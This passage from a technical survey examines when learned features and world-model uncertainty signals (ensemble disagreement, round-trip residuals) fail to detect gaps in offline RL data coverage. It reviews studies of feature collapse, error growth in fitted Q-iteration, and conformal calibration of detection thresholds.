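Later work has kept both the diagnosis and the remedy. Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Transformed Latent Variable Multi-Output Gaussian Processes*, cite feature collapse as a reason for overconfident predictions and constrain their network in a similar way. Their main aim is to predict thousands of related quantities accurately, so their results say little about detecting unfamiliar inputs. (A later section covers experiments from 2026 on learned world models.)

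### Good features for a policy can still give bad estimates

Wang, Salakhutdinov and colleagues (2021), in *Instabilities of Offline RL with Pre-Trained Neural Representation*, tested whether learning the features from richer data avoids these problems, using a very favourable case. They used six standard control tasks: balancing a pole on a cart, driving a car up a hill, and moving four simulated robots (Ant, HalfCheetah, Hopper and Walker2d). For each task they trained a policy online, with free access to the environment. They used the final policy as the queried policy and took the features from the last hidden layer of its value network, so a linear function of these features can represent the policy's values well.

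They then controlled how far the data departed from the queried policy. Every dataset contained one million samples from that policy, plus either 0.5, 1 or 2 million samples from random behaviour or one million from one of four weaker policies. Even in the most diluted dataset, a third of the samples came from the queried policy, so no density ratio exceeds 3. The relative condition number is therefore also at most 3, whatever the features. Coverage is excellent by the measures in the earlier sections.

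Wang and colleagues estimated the policy's value with two methods based on linear regression. Fitted Q-iteration repeatedly fits a linear function of the features to the reward plus the estimated value of the next state-action pair. Least-squares temporal difference learning (LSTD) solves directly for the end point of this process. Wang and colleagues used both methods with the regulariser that worked best in hindsight, which a verifier could not identify. The table shows LSTD's typical errors when random behaviour was added to the data.

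| Robot | Average true value | No added data | 0.5 million added | 1 million added | 2 million added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 321 | 2.2 | 9.4 | 13.2 | 16.9 |
| Walker2d | 337 | 13.9 | 32.7 | 45.6 | 67.8 |

The dataset always included the queried policy's own samples, yet the error grew almost eightfold for Hopper and fivefold for Walker2d, where it reached a fifth of the true value.

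Fitted Q-iteration could fail much more severely. With data from weaker policies, its error exceeded 1,000 in 9 of the 24 combinations of task and policy, including one on the pole-balancing task, where true values average about 90. In 19 of the 24, the error was larger than the difference in value between the queried policy and the weaker one, so a verifier could not have relied on these estimates to tell which policy was better. The error did not grow steadily as the added policy became worse. On the pole-balancing task, it was above 1,000 with the second-best of the weaker policies but only 9 with the third-best.

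The reason is that each round of regression can enlarge the error of the previous one. Wang and colleagues show that the coefficient error after $T$ rounds contains the term $(\gamma L)^T\theta$, where $\theta$ is the true coefficient vector and

$$L=\hat\Lambda^{-1}\,\frac1n\sum_i\phi_i\,\phi_i^{+\top}.$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the feature vector of a recorded pair, $\phi_i^+$ is the feature vector of the next pair under the queried policy, and $\hat\Lambda$ is the average of $\phi_i\phi_i^\top$ plus a small regulariser. Suppose there is one feature, equal to 1 at every recorded pair and 1.2 at every next pair. With $\gamma=0.99$, each round multiplies the error by about 1.19, so 100 rounds multiply it by about 30 million.

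They confirmed this in a simulation with 100 features and either 100 or 200 records. The features were random and covered every direction. The error grew exponentially in both cases, but more slowly with 200 records.

They also show that this growth does not occur if the second moment of the next pairs' features is less than $1/\gamma^2$ times that of the data in every direction. For $\gamma=0.99$, this allows an excess of only 2 per cent. Completeness, the stronger structural condition from the section on known features, also prevents the growth, but one cannot verify from the data that the features satisfy it. Random features, which involve no training on the task, gave similar results to the pre-trained ones, so poor training is unlikely to be the explanation.

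These experiments show that a coverage test on learned features can correctly pass while the value estimate built on the same features is far off. They do not show that every kind of evaluation would fail on these datasets. Wang and colleagues point out that importance weighting would work well with the correct weights, because so much of the data comes from the queried policy. The error bound for world models in the first section would also apply, with a concentrability coefficient of at most 3, if the candidate models include the true one.

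The later lower bound by Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues covers any evaluator that is given only a set of candidate value functions, which suggests that the problem is not confined to these two methods.

### Separate data for learning and testing

A simple precaution is to split the log, learn the feature map from one part, and compute the covariance matrix from the other. This prevents the network from adapting its features to the records that the test uses.

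Choosing the feature map after looking at the data is a minor problem when the set $\Phi$ of candidate maps is finite. Uehara and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the widths computed from the sample match those from the full data distribution up to a constant factor, for every map in $\Phi$ at once. The result therefore holds for whichever map the data leads us to choose. It requires a larger regulariser, of order $d\log(|\Phi|/\delta)$. With ten features, a million maps and $\delta=0.05$, this is about 170, ignoring constants.

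A neural network has no such finite list of maps, so splitting the records is still sensible. If each part gets half, the widths in well-recorded directions grow by a factor of about 1.4. The second part also allows a fair estimate of how often the test flags familiar pairs.

But splitting the data does not help against collapse. In the worked example, both parts contain only records of action $a$. Only a record of $b$ could show that the map is wrong, and none can be added because the dataset is fixed.

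### Networks that preserve distances

The constraint in the image experiment aims at collapse directly. It asks for a bi-Lipschitz map, which satisfies

$$\ell\,\|x-y\|\ \le\ \|\hat\phi(x)-\hat\phi(y)\|\ \le\ L\,\|x-y\|$$

for all inputs $x$ and $y$, with constants $0<\ell\le L$. The lower limit stops the network from merging distant inputs, and the upper limit keeps the map smooth.

In the worked example of the failure, suppose the inputs for $a$ and $b$ are one unit apart and $\ell=0.5$. The two feature vectors must then be at least 0.5 apart. If both have length 1, the query's width is at least 0.49 instead of 0.0995, so the verifier has a good chance of detecting the gap.

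van Amersfoort and colleagues describe three ways to build such a network. A penalty on the network's gradients is easy to add, but it only encourages the property and can make training unstable. Reversible networks can guarantee it, but they use much more memory and can be difficult to train. Their own choice is to use residual layers, which add a correction $g(x)$ to their input $x$, together with spectral normalisation, which limits how strongly each layer's weights can stretch a vector.

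If $g$ changes by at most $c<1$ per unit of distance, a residual layer $x+g(x)$ keeps every distance at no less than $1-c$ times its original size. This guarantee weakens quickly with depth. For $c=0.9$ and five layers, distances can shrink by a factor of 100,000. For $c\ge1$ there is no guarantee, since $g(x)=-x$ then satisfies the limit and the layer maps every input to zero.

In the image experiment, van Amersfoort and colleagues set the limit on the weights to 3, the lowest value that did not noticeably reduce accuracy. Their good detection results are therefore empirical and do not follow from the inequality. They acknowledge that the method cannot guarantee correct uncertainty estimates, in particular because some layers reduce the image's resolution and do not preserve distances.

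Even a perfect distance-preserving map has a drawback, because it must also preserve differences that do not matter. For example, switching on a lamp in a robot's workspace changes the camera images a great deal but does not change how the robot moves. In a block MDP, a special case of a low-rank MDP in which many observations share one hidden state, the true map gives the images with and without the lamp the same vector, but a distance-preserving map must separate them. At best, it contains the true features plus extra coordinates for the lighting. The error bound then still holds, but a query with the lamp on can get a large width even if the data cover the movement well.

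I know of no experiment on this constraint that measures such false alarms. The image test does not measure them, because it compares two unrelated sets of photographs.

A test on medical data by van Amersfoort and colleagues is somewhat more informative. They predicted treatment effects for about 750 infants, using data that may lack treated or untreated counterparts for some kinds of patient. Referring the most uncertain 10 per cent to an expert gave an error of 0.48 on the remaining patients, compared with 0.91 when they chose the 10 per cent at random. The uncertainty score therefore ranked patients usefully in that dataset, but a table of patient characteristics probably contains far fewer irrelevant differences than a camera image.

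### The worst case over every model that fits

A verifier can also refuse to choose one feature map. Uehara and Sun keep every candidate model whose predictions on the records are close to those of the best-fitting model $\hat P$:

$$\mathcal M_D=\Big\{P\in\mathcal M:\ \frac1n\sum_i \mathrm{TV}\big(\hat P(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i),\,P(\cdot\mid s_i,a_i)\big)^2\le\xi\Big\},$$

where TV is the total variation distance and $\xi$ is proportional to $\log(|\mathcal M|/\delta)/n$. Their learner gives each policy its lowest value under any model in this set. A verifier can compute the highest value as well. If $\mathcal M$ contains the true model, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ the true model is in $\mathcal M_D$, and the policy's true value lies between the two extremes. This holds without any assumption about coverage.

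In the worked example of failure, the true and collapsed maps both fit the data, so the probability of danger after $b$ could be anywhere from about 10 to 80 per cent. This wide interval reveals the gap in coverage, but if the class contained only collapsed maps, the interval would be narrow and wrong.

The choice of class therefore determines which policies count as covered. Uehara and Sun express this in a coverage number that compares model errors under the policy with errors under the data:

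$$C^\dagger_\pi=\sup_{P'\in\mathcal M}\frac{\mathbb E_{d^\pi}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P',P)^2\big]}{\mathbb E_{d^D}\big[\mathrm{TV}(P',P)^2\big]},$$

where $P$ is the true model. In the example, the collapsed model has an error of 0.7 at the query and no error on the data, so the number is infinite. Removing that model from the class could make the number finite, although neither the data nor the policy would have changed.

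A richer class is more likely to contain the true model, but it also contains more models whose predictions differ away from the data. Uehara and Sun show that when the class allows every possible transition function, $C^\dagger_\pi$ equals the concentrability coefficient. The test then reduces to counting, which in a large state space flags nearly every state-action pair the policy reaches.

The problem can also affect recorded pairs. For 1,000 states, four actions and a million records, the formula for $\xi$ gives at least 4, before constants and a logarithmic factor. A squared total variation distance never exceeds 1, so the set would exclude no model. Large neural networks pose a similar difficulty, because two networks that fit the log closely can still make very different predictions for an image unlike any in the log.

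The search over all fitting models is also hard to carry out. Uehara and colleagues developed REP-LCB partly because it needs only one maximum-likelihood fit. The search has a much better statistical bound, with a factor of at most $d\,\omega_\pi$ in place of $d^4\omega^2$, where $\omega_\pi$ is the largest ratio of the queried policy's action probability to the behaviour policy's. With ten features and both $\omega$ and $\omega_\pi$ equal to 4, that means 4,000 times fewer records, ignoring constants. An ensemble is a substitute that takes less computation, but its few members may all collapse the same pairs.

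### Using the behaviour policy's action probabilities

Huang and colleagues extend their clipped-occupancy method, FORC, to unknown density features without taking a worst case. They assume a finite set of candidate feature maps that contains the true one, and fit the density ratios using functions linear in any one of the candidates. The required number of runs grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. At 95 per cent confidence, a million candidates require about six times as many runs as a single known feature map, up to hidden logarithmic factors.

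One fitted map is enough here because the method estimates only the clipped occupancy, which excludes behaviour where there are no data. In the worked failure, the behaviour policy gives $b$ probability zero, so clipping removes all behaviour that passes through $b$, whatever the learned features are.

A verifier can sometimes check coverage without a feature map. Suppose the log consists of complete runs that start in the same way as the queried policy's runs. Every state that the queried policy can reach through covered pairs then also occurs under the behaviour policy. The first uncovered pair must therefore combine a covered state with an action that the behaviour policy never takes there. A verifier that knows the behaviour policy's action probabilities can recognise such an action because its probability is zero. It then needs learned features only to estimate how often the queried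 policy reaches an uncovered pair.

Many logs do not include these probabilities, so the verifier has to estimate them from the recorded actions. A network trained to estimate them can give $b$ a positive probability in a state where the operator never used it, because the operator used it in other states that the network treats as similar.

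## Experiments on uncertainty signals in learned world models

When states are camera images, a verifier often simulates the queried policy in a latent world model. The model's encoder turns an image into a latent state, a much shorter list of numbers, and its latent transition predicts the next latent state from the current one and an action. In an imagined rollout, the model encodes one real image and then feeds each predicted latent state back into the transition, while the policy picks the actions. Other networks predict rewards or images from the latent states. In Dreamer, a widely used family of these models, the transition is a recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which also carries a memory of earlier steps.

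Some safety methods already depend on uncertainty signals from learned world models. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) uses such a signal to steer a robot arm away from situations unlike the model's training data. Four studies from 2026 tested how well these signals track the errors they are meant to detect.

### One-step error and rollout error

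A signal can be accurate about every single step and still miss the error of the whole rollout. Let $\varepsilon$ be the largest error the transition makes in one step from a true latent state. Suppose also that one step of the learned transition puts any two latent states at most $L$ times as far apart as they were before. If $e_k$ is the distance between the imagined and true latent states after $k$ steps, then

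$$e_{k+1}\le L\,e_k+\varepsilon.$$

In *Understanding Rollout Error in Graph World Models* (2026), the error bound levels off if $L<1$, grows in proportion to the number of steps if $L=1$, and grows exponentially if $L>1$. After 50 steps, the bound is about $10\varepsilon$ for $L=0.9$, $50\varepsilon$ for $L=1$ and $1{,}160\varepsilon$ for $L=1.1$.

A rollout's error can be large even when $L$ is below 1, because $\varepsilon$ includes errors at true states where there are no data. Suppose the records contain only the latent state 0, and the real environment leaves every state unchanged. One model multiplies the state by 0.8 at each step and another by 0.7. Both fit the records perfectly. The table shows a rollout of the first model from state 5, which is not in the records. The disagreement is the gap between the two models' next predictions from the imagined state.

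| Step | Imagined state | True state | Error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.00 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 4.00 | 5 | 1.00 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 1.64 | 5 | 3.36 | 0.16 |
| 10 | 0.54 | 5 | 4.46 | 0.05 |
| 20 | 0.06 | 5 | 4.94 | 0.01 |

The disagreement falls because the imagined state becomes familiar, even though the true state never moves. Running the two models separately would not help for long, since both would be close to 0 after 20 steps.

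A verifier that stops each rollout at the first unfamiliar state-action pair would do well here, because disagreement is highest at the start. The method fails if the real run leaves the data while the imagined one stays within it, because the share of stopped rollouts then underestimates the missing mass.

### Falling disagreement in Dreamer-style models

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in two versions of the RSSM. They trained both on four simulated control tasks: swinging up a pole on a cart, and making three different robots run or hop. Each task had five training runs of a million environment steps. They also trained an ensemble of five networks to predict the next latent state from the current one and the action, and used the networks' disagreement as the uncertainty signal.

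For each training run, they picked the ten states with the lowest disagreement as familiar starting points and the ten with the highest as unfamiliar ones. They ran the trained policy ten times from each state, for 50 imagined steps each time. A decoder read the robot's body positions from the latent states, and a simulator executed the same actions to give the true positions.

Disagreement stayed low from familiar starts. From unfamiliar starts, it began high but soon fell to the same level. Meanwhile, the physical error grew in both cases. When the model received a real image at every step, its predictions stayed accurate from familiar starts and improved from unfamiliar ones.

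Berger and colleagues attribute this to an attractor effect in which the transition pulls imagined states toward regions with plenty of training data. They support the idea with two-dimensional plots of how latent states move, but describe the plots as observations rather than definitive findings.

Choosing the unfamiliar starts for their high disagreement could by itself produce part of the fall in disagreement. Disagreement varies from moment to moment, so the ten highest values in a large pool will include some temporary peaks. If disagreement has a linear relationship with its value ten steps later, with a correlation of 0.2, states picked at four standard deviations above the mean would average only 0.8 standard deviations above it ten steps later, even without an attractor. The trained policy may also bring the robot back to its usual movements, in which case lower disagreement would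 be appropriate. A stronger test would choose the starts by some other criterion, such as a push of known size, and also track disagreement along the real run.

The result from familiar starts is harder to attribute to chance. Berger and colleagues chose these states for their low disagreement, so chance variation should have made disagreement rise afterwards, but it stayed low while the physical error grew. This result also matters more for a verifier, because a queried policy will usually start in familiar states.

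In rollouts from 1,000 random starts per training run, the model also predicted systematically higher rewards than the simulator gave for the same actions. The selection of starting states cannot explain this difference. It possibly arose because the training data came from a steadily improving policy, so the regions best covered by the data also had high rewards. The model could then predict rewards incorrectly without the ensemble indicating high uncertainty.

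Some of the failure may come from how researchers compute disagreement. The ensemble in this study makes one-step predictions from a single imagined state, so its spread omits differences that would build up over many steps. If two models' predictions always differ by 1 millimetre in the same direction, separate rollouts could be 100 millimetres apart after 100 steps, but the spread from a shared state would still be 1 millimetre.

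*Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (Singh, 2026) measured this effect in a world model for a walking robot. The model's state is 45 measurements, such as joint angles, and includes no images. The published code averages the predictions of five output heads at each step and feeds the average back to all of them. After 100 steps, only 4.6 per cent of the true values were within one predicted standard deviation, compared with 68 per cent for a well-calibrated estimate. A companion paper, *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (Singh, 2026), raised the figure to 33 per cent by letting each head continue from its own predictions.

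Disagreement still ranked this model's errors well, with a rank correlation of 0.90 at 100 steps. Much of that correlation arose because error and disagreement both grow over a rollout and differ between rollouts. Singh found a correlation of 0.42 with the rollout and step held fixed. The test episodes may also have been in the model's training data, which would make both correlations higher than they would be on new data.

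### Familiar and random actions

*The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) examined how well disagreement among five transition networks tracks prediction error under different actions. The networks shared one fixed image encoder and were tested on Cheetah, a simulated running robot. Under the actions of a policy trained for the task, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.678 with the error in the predicted features. Under random actions, the correlation was 0.027, with a 95 per cent interval from $-0.029$ to 0.080. A follow-up experiment made the starting situations and the actions less typical in separate stages, and the correlation fell in both cases.

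Disagreement could still detect random actions even if its correlation with error is near zero under them. Suppose disagreement lies between 1 and 2 in every familiar run and between 5 and 6 in every random one. It would then identify random runs perfectly, even if it could not tell which random run had the largest error. A coverage test needs disagreement to be higher outside the data. A penalty like MOPO's also needs disagreement to rank errors correctly, which is all that Vakalis's two correlations measure.

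The study also tested a correction that averages disagreement with a measure of distance from the training data. The correction raised the rank correlation by 0.024 in the model family used to develop it. Vakalis then applied the same formula to two other families, with the following rank correlations.

| Model family | Disagreement alone | Disagreement and distance | Distance alone |
|---|---|---|---|
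| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.756 | 0.521 |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.388 | 0.140 |

The correction made the ranking slightly worse in both families, and the 95 per cent intervals for the change exclude zero. A different weighting might have helped, but a verifier would need examples of a new model's errors away from the data to choose the weights for that model, and a fixed dataset has none. The distance also depends on learned features, so feature collapse could make unfamiliar inputs seem close to the data.

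These correlations all concern errors in latent features or quantities read from them, but a small feature error can accompany a large physical one. In three LeWorldModel networks, Vakalis compared the predicted and real effects of changing an action. The predicted change in features pointed in nearly the right direction overall, with a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89. But the part of the change that encoded the robot's speed was almost at right angles to the real effect, and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large. A model whose features look accurate could therefore badly mislead a verifier checking a claim about speed.

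Vakalis's tests covered only five environment steps, and the uncertainty experiments used a single task, so they provide no evidence about long rollouts.

### Physical errors in a pushing task

In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) compared disagreement directly with physical error. In their simulated task, a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a flat surface. Their world model, DINO-WM, uses a fixed, general-purpose image encoder, so only the transition network learns from the task's records. They trained three transition networks and a separate network, the probe, which reads the block's position from a latent state.

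For one-step predictions under familiar conditions, disagreement had a rank correlation of 0.56 with the physical error and an AUROC of 0.80 for detecting the worst quarter of predictions. In imagined rollouts, the correlation fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by step 15.

Khan and Šiljak calculated these correlations separately for each step. When they pooled all the steps, the step number alone ranked errors as accurately as disagreement did, because errors grow over time. A high pooled correlation is therefore weak evidence that a signal can distinguish good rollouts from bad ones of the same length.

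The experiments then changed the actions, the physics or the lighting, and compared each changed run with a matching unchanged run. The results for unfamiliar actions are from the tenth step of an imagined rollout, while the others are from one-step predictions based on the last three real images.

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar actions | 2.6 times | 1.2 times |
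| Slippery floor | 2.79 times | 0.77 times |
| Higher friction during the run | 1.45 times | 1.07 times |
| Different lighting | no real change | 1.13 times |

The test with unfamiliar actions most closely resembles missing coverage, because the environment is the same and only the behaviour is new. Disagreement in that test rose to 1.2 times its familiar level, which is hard to detect. Suppose the logarithm of disagreement is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5, and a verifier sets the threshold to flag 5 per cent of familiar cases. If unfamiliar actions multiply every value by 1.2, the verifier will flag only about 10 per cent of them. If a signal with the same spread rose to 2.6 times its familiar level, as the error did, the verifier would flag about 60 per cent.

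By step 50, disagreement was lower in rollouts with unfamiliar actions than in those with familiar ones. A verifier that used only disagreement at the end of a long rollout would therefore rank the unfamiliar behaviour as safer.

The slippery floor differs because it changes the dynamics, as the worn fan did in the toy machine, and no test on old records can detect that. Khan and Šiljak gave the ensemble new images from the slippery floor, which could have revealed the change, but the ensemble's disagreement fell. With a threshold that flagged 5 per cent of unchanged runs, it flagged only 2 per cent of the slippery ones.

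To find out why, they replaced the two earlier images in the model's input with copies of the current one, which removed all evidence of the block's motion. This barely changed the prediction error, even on the slippery floor, where the motion matters most. The transition model had apparently not learned to use the block's motion. In the training data, the block moved only while the pusher touched it, so the current image and action were nearly enough to predict the next state. A more varied ensemble would probably not solve this if none of its members used the motion.

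The observed residual did rise on the slippery floor, by a factor of 2.08. *When World Models Lie* (2026) similarly uses real observations to estimate a world model's error during deployment and adjust its safety estimates. Both approaches require running the policy first.

The ensemble in this study had only three members, each trained for about 5 per cent as many steps as the published DINO-WM model, and their prediction errors were more than twice those of the published model. Comparing matched runs cancels out any constant factor in disagreement, but longer training could also change how the members respond to unfamiliar actions. The published model is a single network, so Khan and Šiljak could use it to confirm the result about motion but not the results about disagreement.

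The probe also adds some uncertainty. Its median error in the one-step tests was 4.8 pixels, compared with a median prediction error of 7.9 pixels. Correcting for the probe's bias made the effect of the slippery floor slightly larger, so the probe is unlikely to have caused that effect. The study covers only one model and one task.

### More favourable results from image-generating models

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, are more optimistic. They use "hallucination" for predictions that look plausible but depart from what really happens, and argue that its main cause is poor data coverage. They trained a model based on Dreamer 4, with 350 million parameters, on 200 simulated tasks and kept ten more tasks for testing. Their three signals come from this one model and need no ensemble:

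- **Round-trip residual.** Decode the predicted latent state into an image, encode that image again, and measure how far the result is from the original latent state.
- **Flow instability.** The model produces each latent state by removing noise in several small steps. This signal measures how much its estimate of the final result changes between steps.
- **Inter-seed variance.** Repeat the same prediction with different random noise and measure the spread.

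All three signals also rise when a lot is moving in the scene, so Hansen and Wang divide them by the amount of motion. On about 9,000 held-out sequences of 24 frames from the training tasks, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80, in absolute value, with rollout quality.

They also tested how well the signals detect two kinds of failure. In one, the model largely ignores the action. In the other, its predicted images are no closer to the real ones than a repeated copy of the last real image. The table gives the AUROC for each.

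| Signal | Ignored action | No better than a repeated image |
|---|---|---|
| Round-trip residual | 0.887 | 0.919 |
| Flow instability | 0.868 | 0.939 |
| Inter-seed variance | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| Amount of motion alone | 0.803 | 0.927 |
| Distance to nearest records | 0.814 | 0.731 |

The figures in the last column are less impressive than they look, because motion alone scores 0.927. When nothing moves, repeating the previous image gives a perfect prediction, which even a very accurate model cannot beat. Scenes with little or no motion will therefore often count as failures, and dividing a signal by the amount of motion raises it in those same scenes. The signals add more when detecting ignored actions, where motion alone scores 0.803.

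These tests all used tasks from the training set. On the ten unseen tasks, the model's predictions were far less accurate than simply repeating an image. The average round-trip residual was 3.86 on these tasks, compared with 1.33 on ten familiar ones. The residual was therefore much higher where coverage was missing, although this compares only two group averages.

Hansen and Wang also tried to repair the gaps. First, they continued training on the existing records but sampled every task equally often, so tasks with short episodes were no longer undersampled. Rollout quality improved by 0.88 decibels on a standard measure of image accuracy. Equal sampling makes better use of sparse data, but it cannot fill a gap where there are no records.

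They then collected 50 new runs for each of 20 tasks, including the ten unseen ones, and trained the model further. One method used the round-trip residual to choose what to explore. The table shows the results on the unseen tasks. Rollout quality is measured relative to a repeated image, and the planning score, from 0 to 1, measures how useful the model is for choosing actions.

| New data | Rollout quality (decibels) | Planning score |
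|---|---|---|
| None | $-12.52$ | 0.276 |
| Random actions | $+2.66$ | 0.228 |
| Exploration guided by the residual | $+3.00$ | 0.325 |
| Expert policy | $+2.84$ | 0.362 |
| Human play | $+3.89$ | 0.362 |

The large improvement after adding data supports the view that missing coverage caused these failures. But data from random actions produced most of the gain in rollout quality, and choosing data by the residual added only 0.34 decibels. Choosing by the residual gave a larger advantage in planning, though each score comes from only three episodes per task. A verifier with a fixed dataset cannot collect more data to fix such failures.

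### Where the studies agree and conflict

In all four studies, uncertainty signals were informative close to the training data. The reported correlations of 0.56, 0.678 and about 0.80 are not directly comparable because they concern block position, feature errors and image quality. The evidence that the signals become less informative over long rollouts comes from Berger and colleagues and from Khan and Šiljak. Vakalis and Hansen and Wang tested much shorter sequences.

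The studies' results differ more away from the data, perhaps partly because different things were unfamiliar in each. Hansen and Wang's unseen tasks look different from the training tasks, so the encoder and decoder handle the images themselves poorly. In Khan and Šiljak's test, the scene was familiar and only the actions were new. That test is closer to how a policy first leaves the data, which is by taking a new action in a covered state.

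*Lucid Dreaming for World Models* (Wen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) also replaced the actions in imagined rollouts with random ones and measured how much various uncertainty signals rose. The table shows the results for an ensemble of latent predictors, where 1 means no change. The first three tasks are robot control problems and Crafter is a game.

| World model | Walker | Cheetah | Pendulum | Crafter |
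|---|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 1.04 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| R2-Dreamer | 1.33 | 1.04 | 0.96 | 1.04 |
| EMERALD | 1.53 | 1.72 | 1.34 | 1.01 |
| OC-STORM | 4.18 | 2.18 | 0.86 | 1.35 |

Ensemble disagreement hardly changed in DreamerV3 but more than quadrupled for one task in OC-STORM. A result from one world model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when the method is the same.

Wen and colleagues also opened a maze room that had been closed during training, with familiar-looking walls but a new layout. The ensemble distinguished views of the room from familiar views with an AUROC of 0.83 in EMERALD and 0.59 in OC-STORM. In the other two models the AUROC was 0.33, so the ensemble's uncertainty was usually lower for the new room than for the rest of the maze. Wen and colleagues designed these tests to show the advantages of their own method, which did better in most comparisons.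 The tests measure whether signals respond to a change, not how well they track physical error.

The findings conflict most clearly on the attractor, the pull toward familiar regions. In familiar rollouts, Berger and colleagues found that disagreement stayed low over 50 steps, whereas Khan and Šiljak found that it rose roughly in proportion to the number of steps. Khan and Šiljak conclude from these rollouts alone that the attractor does not reproduce in their model. Under unfamiliar actions, however, disagreement ended below the familiar level, which is compatible with an attractor. Vakalis found that imagined states moved toward the training data and away from the real trajectories, but the results did not meet the study's preset criteria for an attractor.

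The models also differ in ways that could explain the conflict. Berger and colleagues trained their encoder and recurrent transition model together, and they suspect that joint training creates the pull. Khan and Šiljak used a fixed encoder and a transition model that was not recurrent. Applying the same ensemble method to both kinds of model, from starting states chosen without regard to disagreement, would help show whether the architecture or the experimental design explains the conflict.

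## Setting the threshold and testing the detector

A verifier needs a cut-off to turn a coverage score into a decision. If the cut-off is too low, the test raises false alarms on queries the data cover, and if it is too high, the test misses queries the data do not cover.

### A cut-off derived from the claim

When a theorem links the score to the model's error, the cut-off can be calculated from the largest error acceptable for the claim. In a linear MDP with known features, the error at a state-action pair is at most a constant times the pair's covariance width, so the cut-off is the largest acceptable error divided by that constant. The constant was 5.3 in the earlier example with 104 records, so an acceptable error of 0.05 gives a cut-off of 0.0094. This is about a tenth of the smallest width in that example, so every query in it would fail the test.

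For a whole policy, suppose the verifier simulates runs of $H$ steps, stops each one at its first flagged pair and counts a stopped run as a failure. Let $\hat q$ be the share of simulated runs that fail or stop. If the model's next-state distribution at every unflagged pair is within total variation distance $\epsilon$ of the true one, one can match simulated runs with real ones so that they diverge with probability at most $\epsilon$ per step. Apart from sampling error, this gives

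$$\Pr(\text{failure})\ \le\ \hat q+H\epsilon.$$

If the claim allows a 10 per cent failure rate, $\hat q$ is 5 per cent and runs last 100 steps, then $\epsilon$ can be at most 0.0005. The cut-off is the highest score at which the theorem still guarantees $\epsilon \le 0.0005$.

### Calibration on held-out runs

Neural scores rarely come with such a theorem, so the verifier has to calibrate the cut-off on data. The usual method is conformal prediction, which ranks a new score among scores from held-out records. The verifier sets aside $N$ logged runs that played no part in training the model or the detector, and gives each run one score, such as the highest score of any of its steps. If a new run comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to take any of the $N+1$ places in the joint ranking, ignoring ties. For a false-alarm rate of at most $\alpha$, the cut-off is the $k$-th smallest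 held-out score, where

$$k=\lceil(1-\alpha)(N+1)\rceil.$$

With 1,000 held-out runs and a 5 per cent target, $k$ is 950.95, rounded up to 951. A new run's score exceeds the 951st smallest held-out score only if it ranks in the top 50 of all 1,001 scores, which has a probability of just under 5 per cent.

A small calibration set limits how low $\alpha$ can be. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) notes that the cut-off is finite only if $\alpha$ is at least $1/(N+1)$. Its smallest calibration set had 82 examples, too few for an $\alpha$ of 1 per cent.

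The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is also an average over all the calibration sets the verifier might have drawn. For any one set of 1,000 runs, the true rate will usually lie between 3.7 and 6.4 per cent. *Distributed Interactive Conformal Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a stricter rule, which keeps the rate below the target with a chosen confidence over the calibration data. For 95 per cent confidence, this rule moves the cut-off from the 951st to the 962nd smallest score.

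The ranking argument assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the scores would not change their joint distribution. Scores from independent runs of one source satisfy this, but scores from steps within a run do not, because each step depends on the ones before it. Seo and colleagues therefore calibrate their robot's uncertainty threshold with one score per run, a high quantile of its step scores. This lets a few noisy steps exceed the threshold without an alarm. A verifier that stops each simulated run at its first flagged step should use the maximum step score instead.

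The exchangeability assumption covers only new runs that resemble the log, so the resulting guarantee limits false alarms but not missed detections. A detector that ignored its input and returned a random number would satisfy this guarantee. With a 5 per cent false-alarm target, it would flag 5 per cent of covered runs and miss 95 per cent of uncovered ones.

Real detectors with the same false-alarm rate can also have very different detection rates. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, compared fifteen detectors on six simulated tasks. When cut-offs were set using separate clean runs, nearly all the detectors flagged about 5 per cent of clean steps. When cut-offs were set low enough to catch 95 per cent of anomalous steps, the best detector flagged 13 per cent of clean steps and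 the worst 83 per cent.

A modest change in the cut-off can also greatly affect detection. Seo and colleagues tested their method on a simulated car, using training data that included no states from the failure region. With the calibrated cut-off, the method recognised 95 per cent of unsafe states and 93 per cent of safe ones. When they raised the cut-off by 0.3, it recognised 43 per cent of unsafe states.

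Even for a covered policy, the false-alarm rate per step can exceed the limit by a factor of up to the policy's largest density ratio. *Conformal Off-Policy Prediction for Multi-Agent Systems* (2024) corrects for the change of policy by weighting the calibration data. But a verifier would have to estimate those weights, and like density ratios, they cannot represent behaviour missing from the data.

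The false-alarm target should also depend on the failure rate being claimed. If about 5 per cent of covered runs trigger an alarm and the verifier counts each alarm as a possible failure, it will almost never confirm that at most 1 per cent of runs fail, however safe the policy is. Lowering the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent takes at least 999 held-out runs.

### Many steps and many policies

False alarms add up over a run. With a rate of 1 per cent per step and 100 independent steps, the chance of at least one false alarm is

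$$1-0.99^{100}\approx 63\%.$$

The steps of a real run are not independent, and if false alarms cluster, the chance of at least one in a run is lower than it would be with independent steps. With or without independence, the union bound guarantees that this chance is at most the sum of the chances at each step. For the bound to guarantee at most 5 per cent over a 100-step run, the false-alarm rate must be 0.05 per cent per step, which takes at least 1,999 calibration scores for each step. Setting the threshold from the highest score of each calibration run gives the same guarantee with as few as 19 runs.

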